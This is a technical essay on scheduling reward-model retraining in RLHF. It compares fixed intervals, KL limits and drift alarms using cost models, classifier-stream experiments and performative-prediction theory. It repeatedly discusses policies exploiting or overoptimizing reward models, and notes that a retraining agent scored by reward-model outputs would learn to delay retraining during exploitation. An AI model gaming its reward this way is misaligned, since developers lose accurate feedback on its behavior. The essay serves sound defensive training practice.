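Retraining the reward model too rarely leaves the policy optimizing against an outdated one, while retraining too often wastes labels and disrupts training. A developer can retrain at a fixed interval, after the policy has moved by a set KL divergence, or when a monitor raises an alarm. No published experiment appears to have compared these three rules for reward models during policy training, so the comparison relies on simple cost models and results from other kinds of machine learning.

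### A fixed interval

Suppose an update costs c, and the loss per training step grows by a with each step since the last update. The cost and the loss need a common unit, such as one misranked pair of responses. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) similarly expresses the cost of retraining in units of the errors an outdated model makes.

If the developer updates every T steps, the loss climbs from 0 to aT and averages aT/2. The average cost per step is

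c/T + aT/2

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2c/a)

Suppose the reward model ranks 1,000 pairs per step and its error rate rises by 0.01 percentage points per step, so a = 0.1. If the developer considers an update as bad as 2,000 misranked pairs, the best interval between updates is √(2 × 2,000 / 0.1) = 200 steps. The error rate rises by 2 percentage points over that interval, and the average loss is equivalent to 20 misranked pairs per step, half from updates and half from the added errors.

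Rough estimates of c and a are enough. Updating every 100 or every 400 steps costs 25 per step instead of 20, and a developer would have to misjudge the ratio c/a by a factor of four to choose either interval.

Errors may also grow faster over time, because an exploit can spread quickly once the policy finds it. If the loss after s steps is bs², the best interval is (3c/2b)^(1/3). With b = 0.0005, the loss again reaches 20 after 200 steps, and the best interval is 182 steps. Doubling that interval raises the average cost by 67%, while halving it raises the cost by 42%. A developer who is unsure of the best interval should therefore retrain early.

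Real drift rarely follows a neat curve. *Cost-Effective Retraining* calculates a cost for each batch of data, which is the old model's extra errors on that batch if the developer keeps it, or a set amount if the developer retrains. A strategy's total cost is the sum over all batches. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) uses a similar total. This approach allows uneven intervals between retraining runs, but the developer has to predict how quickly the current model will deteriorate.

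### Label delays and unstable updates

Suppose collecting labels and retraining takes d steps, and policy training continues in the meantime. Each new reward model is already d steps out of date when it is ready, which adds a × d to the cost of every step. The best interval T stays the same because the added cost doesn't depend on it. With d = 100, the average cost rises from 20 to 30.

Pausing policy training during the wait avoids this loss but leaves hardware idle. If the idle time costs w for each step the policy could have taken, every update costs c + wd. Comparing the two averages shows that pausing is cheaper when

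w < √(2ac) + ad/2

In the example, the limit is 25. At w = 10, the average cost per step is 24.5 for pausing and 30 for training through the delay.

Updates can also disrupt training. For example, Ackermann and colleagues found that PPO's value function is inaccurate for a while after each reset. If the disruption adds 30 to the loss right after an update and falls linearly to zero over 100 steps, each update adds 1,500 to the total loss, and the best interval between updates becomes longer.

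| Situation | Cost of an update | Best interval | Average cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay or disruption | 2,000 | 200 steps | 20.0 |
| Labels 100 steps late, training continues | 2,000 | 200 steps | 30.0 |
| Labels 100 steps late, training pauses (w = 10) | 3,000 | 245 steps | 24.5 |
| No delay, disruption after each update | 3,500 | 265 steps | 26.5 |
| Training pauses, disruption after each update | 4,500 | 300 steps | 30.0 |

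These figures probably understate the case for pausing. They leave out any loss after a new reward model arrives, but the policy may keep the bad behavior it learned from the old one.

### KL limits and alarms

A KL limit triggers reward model retraining when the policy has moved, say, 5 nats from the version that generated the responses in the newest comparisons. Unlike a fixed interval, it leads to earlier retraining when the policy changes faster. The limit should also reflect how much data the developer has, since a preference dataset supports only a limited KL budget.

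The average score in the normal model grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so raising the limit from 2 to 8 nats only doubles the score gain before the next update. The rule also fails for exploits that need very little KL divergence, as in the legal training run.

An alarm is most useful when problems appear suddenly and at unpredictable times. Suppose a new exploit appears about once every 2,000 steps and causes a loss of 50 per step until the next update, which again counts as a loss of 2,000. With a fixed update interval, an exploit lasts half an interval on average. The best interval is 400 steps, which gives an average loss of 10 per step. If an alarm leads to an update 100 steps after each exploit appears, the average loss is (2,000 + 50 × 100)/2,000 = 3.5 per step. The alarm is better as long as the delay is under 360 steps.

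Monitoring and false alarms reduce this advantage. If a false alarm triggered an unnecessary update every 500 steps, that would add 4 per step. Even simulated checks take a lot of computation. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, four rounds of training took about 35 hours on one GPU, and scoring the saved policies with the gold model took another 18 hours.

Slow drift can also fail to trigger an alarm, as Dasari's simulations with ADWIN showed. A sensible default is to retrain on a confirmed alarm and, even without an alarm, to collect new labels before the policy exceeds a maximum number of steps or a maximum KL divergence.

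Developers have described updating reward models both on fixed schedules and in response to alarms. Bai and colleagues retrained roughly once a week. Meta's report on its Llama 2 chat models (2023) describes regular rounds in which annotators compared responses from the newest versions to keep the reward model accurate on current outputs. Gauthier and colleagues list Llama 2 and Google's Gemini among the systems whose developers periodically retrained the reward model. The Chinese company MiniMax used something closer to an alarm for its M1 model (2025). It monitored length bias during reinforcement learning and recalibrated the reward model when the policy began to gain reward through longer answers. These descriptions of practice don't establish which rule works best.

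### What an alarm should lead to

Updating the reward model immediately after an alarm can make matters worse if the new labels are faulty. The developer should first have trusted annotators compare a few hundred current responses, including many with unusually high scores, and rejudge some old pairs. The developer can then use their findings to decide whether to retrain, pause or roll back.

| Finding | Response |
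|---|---|
| The reward model still agrees with trusted annotators | Continue training and repair the monitor or judge |
| The labels are too few or too inconsistent to decide | Pause, or train more cautiously, while collecting more |
| The reward model has become less accurate, but the policy is still improving | Retrain the reward model and continue from the current policy |
| The policy is worse than an earlier version | Retrain the reward model and return to the earlier policy |
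| A newly retrained reward model is worse than the old one | Restore the old reward model and check the new labels |

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, published in November 2026, tests a framework of this kind on ordinary classifiers. Its system, RAR, retrains only if three conditions hold:

1. A drift detector has raised an alarm.
2. At least 70% of the examples in the training window have labels.
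3. The current model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount since before the drift.

If the detector raises an alarm but another condition for retraining isn't met, RAR alerts an operator and keeps the current model. A retrained model first handles 20% of the incoming examples, and then all of them, while RAR compares it with the old model. RAR restores the old model if the new one does worse by a set margin, performs worse than always guessing the most common class, or receives corrupted inputs. After a rollback caused by corrupted inputs, RAR blocks retraining until the data have been clean for a while or a time limit expires. A reward model needs a similar rule when someone has submitted false preference labels.

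#### Results on 13 data streams

The researchers used eight real streams, including electricity prices, flight delays and insect sensor readings, and five streams with artificial drift or corruption. Labels arrived 800 examples late. They compared RAR with six other policies: never retraining, retraining every 2,700 examples, retraining at every ADWIN alarm, two partial versions of RAR, and a rule that also accounts for cost. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus the costs of its actions.

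When retraining cost as much as one wrong prediction, frequent retraining was best or tied for best on every stream. RAR beat the first three policies simultaneously on only four streams, and only within a limited range of costs:

| Stream | Cost of one retraining, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, corrupted inputs followed by sudden drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
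| Forest cover, gradual drift added | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices, sudden drift added | 237 to 961 |

Frequent retraining was better below these ranges, and never retraining was better above them. The cost-aware rule retrains after an alarm if the fall in accuracy times the expected number of examples until the next alarm exceeds the cost of retraining. It beat RAR on 10 of the 13 streams when that cost was low. A reward model developer could use the same rule. If accuracy has fallen by 5 points and the reward model will rank 1,000 pairs per step for another 100 steps, retraining could prevent up to 5,000 errors, which justifies a retraining cost equivalent to 2,000 errors.

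Removing the trial period for new models, and with it all rollbacks, raised RAR's score on 11 of 13 streams when retraining carried the same penalty as one wrong prediction, because the trial had rejected many models that would have helped. On the stream meant to test rollback, where the corruption was subtle and hard to detect, RAR rolled back after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, but made far fewer correct predictions than a method that simply retrained at every alarm.

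Label delay explains part of the problem. RAR waits for labels once to retrain and once in each of the trial's two stages. With the default settings, a full cycle takes about 6,390 examples, of which label delay accounts for 2,400. If drift occurs more than once per cycle, RAR is still responding to the last change when the next one arrives. Its main practical advantage was that it retrained less often than the simple alarm rule before the artificial change began. On the streams with a known onset, it retrained between one eighth and one third as often during that period.

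These results are weak evidence of how valuable a trial period would be for a reward model. A classifier's wrong prediction doesn't affect its next one, whereas a bad reward model changes the policy, and the damage can remain after the reward model is replaced. Testing a new reward model is also easier, because the developer can compare it with the old one on labelled pairs before using it in training.

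RAR's test for promoting a new model works well for this purpose because it counts only the cases where exactly one model is right. If n₁ is the number of pairs that only the new model ranks correctly, and n₂ the number that only the old one does, then

z = (n₁ − n₂) / √(n₁ + n₂)

Suppose the old reward model is right on 350 of 500 current pairs and the new one on 370. Only the new model is right on n₁ = 60 pairs, and only the old one is right on n₂ = 40. Then z = 2, which is fairly strong evidence that the new model is better. Treating the two accuracies as independent samples would lower z to 1.4. RAR requires a z of at least 1.

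### A learned retraining rule

An algorithm can also learn when to retrain. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) uses a contextual bandit, a method that learns which action yields the highest reward in each situation. After each batch of 200 examples, the agent either updates the model or waits. It estimates the reward of each action from drift and performance statistics, adds a bonus for actions it has tried less often in similar situations, and chooses the action with the higher total. The reward is mainly the change in prediction quality minus penalties for computing time and for updating.

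In the main test, models predicted which flights in a stream of 120,000 would arrive more than 15 minutes late. All policies used the same linear classifier and update method. The figures are averages over six runs. F1 combines the share of predicted delays that were real with the share of real delays that the model predicted.

| Rule | Share of batches with an update | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
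| Every 10 batches | 9.9% | 0.172 | 50.9% |
| Drift above a threshold for 3 batches | 11.5% | 0.155 | 50.0% |
| Learned rule | 1.6% | 0.207 | 50.6% |

The learned rule used 88% less computing time for updates than the fixed interval. Valli V and Ji report that it also predicted better than a fixed schedule with a similar number of updates. But the classifiers had learned almost nothing, since their balanced accuracy was close to the 50% that random guessing gives. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so predicting a delay for every flight would give an F1 of about 0.30, higher than any of these rules. The classifiers' poor performance also makes a test with delayed labels hard to interpret. F1 rose from 0.206 to 0.223 when labels came ten batches late, and it would be surprising if older information improved the predictions.

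When Valli V and Ji based the agent's reward on accuracy instead of F1, the agent updated about 169 times per run instead of 8, and F1 fell from 0.229 to 0.181. An agent that decides when to retrain a reward model needs a reward based on true quality, which requires fresh labels to measure. If its reward came from the reward model's scores instead, it would learn to delay retraining whenever the policy was exploiting the reward model. A single policy training run also offers few opportunities to retrain, so the agent would have to learn from many runs or from simulations.

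### Rolling back the policy

In RAR, rollback restores an earlier version of the predictor, which corresponds to restoring an earlier reward model. When a policy has overoptimized, the developer needs to restore an earlier checkpoint of the policy (a saved copy of its parameters). Correcting the reward model may not be enough, because in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, policies that continued training from an overoptimized version never recovered.

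The developer should choose the checkpoint using fresh labels, since the old reward model will usually score the latest one highest. Suppose an alarm comes at step 900 and the developer saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Detection takes time, so the decline may have begun at step 700 or earlier. Annotators can compare 400 pairs of responses, one from step 700 and one from step 900 in each pair. The standard error of the win rate is 2.5 points, so if step 700 wins at least 55% of the comparisons, it is probably better. Annotators could then compare steps 500 and 700. Choosing a checkpoint that is slightly too early lowers quality only slightly, because Gao and colleagues' reward curves are fairly flat around the peak.

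Rolling back the policy without correcting the reward model would probably lead to the same exploit again. If the reward model has changed, the developer should also reset the value function. The responses the policy wrote after the chosen checkpoint are still worth keeping, since they provide examples of the exploit for training the new reward model.

### Whether repeated retraining settles down

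Wolf and colleagues used a general theory to ask whether repeated retraining converges. The theory comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) and covers predictions that influence what they predict. For example, if a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts that they are likely to default, the higher rate makes default more likely.

Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. For a reward model, this is the distribution of response pairs and preferences after a policy has trained against it. Retraining sets

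θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

where ℓ is the loss. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. Their convergence theorem has three conditions:

- **Sensitivity:** changing the parameters by a distance of 1 moves the data distribution by at most ε, measured by Wasserstein distance.
- **Smoothness:** the gradient of the loss changes by at most β per unit of change in the parameters or the data.
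- **Strong convexity:** the loss curves upward in every direction, with a curvature of at least γ.

Under these conditions, one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two sets of parameters by at most εβ/γ. A unit change in the parameters moves the data by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εβ, and the curvature limits how far the minimum can then move. If ε < γ/β, the factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable model. After five rounds, at most about 3% of the initial distance from that model remains if the factor is 0.5, and at most about 59% if it is 0.9.

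The length example shows how the KL penalty affects this when we retrain the reward model only on the newest responses. If a straight-line reward model has slope c, the next reward model, fitted to responses from the policy trained on the first, has slope 2 − c/(2β), where β is now the KL penalty coefficient.

| KL penalty | Slopes in successive rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25, 1.375 | Converges to 1.33 |
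| 0.5 | 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 | Alternates forever |
| 0.25 | 2, −2, 6, −10, 22 | Swings grow |

#### Whether the conditions hold for reward models

The sensitivity condition is least plausible for a policy trained hard against its reward model, as Wolf and colleagues note about PPO. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) shows that adding an entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs, makes the optimal policy change smoothly with the reward. A KL penalty has a similar effect, but how much the policy can change still depends on the penalty's strength. With the coefficient of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, if two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.001, the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring one e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. A tiny scoring change that reversed their order would almost completely reverse the policy's choice. Real training stops short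 of the optimal policy, so the actual sensitivity is lower.

Strong convexity also fails for neural reward models in general, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge about their own analysis. Even when a developer trains only the final linear layer, the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss for a pair is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one response is preferred to the other. This curvature approaches zero as the model becomes confident. Penalizing large parameters restores some curvature but also pulls scores together. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can converge with a nonconvex loss under slightly different assumptions about how the data respond to the model. A developer would still have to show that a policy trained by reinforcement learning meets those assumptions.

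The theory also assumes that the same reward model always leads to the same data distribution. This is roughly true if every round restarts the policy from the initial model. If training instead continues from the latest policy, the outputs also depend on all the earlier reward models and the theorem no longer applies, which is another reason to restart.

Replacing full retraining with small updates does not avoid the problem. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that γ/β is also the exact threshold for repeated gradient descent. Including data that the model does not affect does help. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if such data make up a share α of the total, the factor εβ/γ shrinks to (1 − α)εβ/γ. If three quarters of the comparisons came from a fixed source, a factor of 2 would fall to 0.5. This may be another reason, besides the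 larger dataset, why keeping old comparisons helped in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions does not hold. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) says more cautiously that convergence is not guaranteed without all three. Retraining may still work well in practice. Wolf and colleagues' reward models came closer to the gold model over four rounds, even though their training probably violated the conditions.

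A reward model can be stable under retraining and still be poor. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a stable model is close to the model with the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces. For a reward model, however, a low loss means only that it accurately predicts people's preferences among the policy's responses, which may all be bad. If a policy gave the same bad answer every time, the reward model would correctly predict that people have no preference between two copies of it, and retraining on those pairs would change nothing.

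A developer can check whether retraining is converging by having successive reward models rank the same response pairs. If each model disagrees with the previous one on 12% of pairs after one round, 6% after the next and 3% after that, retraining is probably converging. Two models trained on identical data with different random seeds also disagree on some pairs, so the developer should measure that baseline disagreement first.
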